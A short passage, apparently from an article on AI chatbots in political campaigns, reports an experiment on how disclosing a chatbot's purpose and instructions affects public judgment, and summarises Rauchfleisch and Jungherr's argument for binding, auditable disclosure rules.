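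In the political experiment, people who saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Sponsors and operators can expect to lose goodwill if they disclose honestly, so they have a reason to report as little as possible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.
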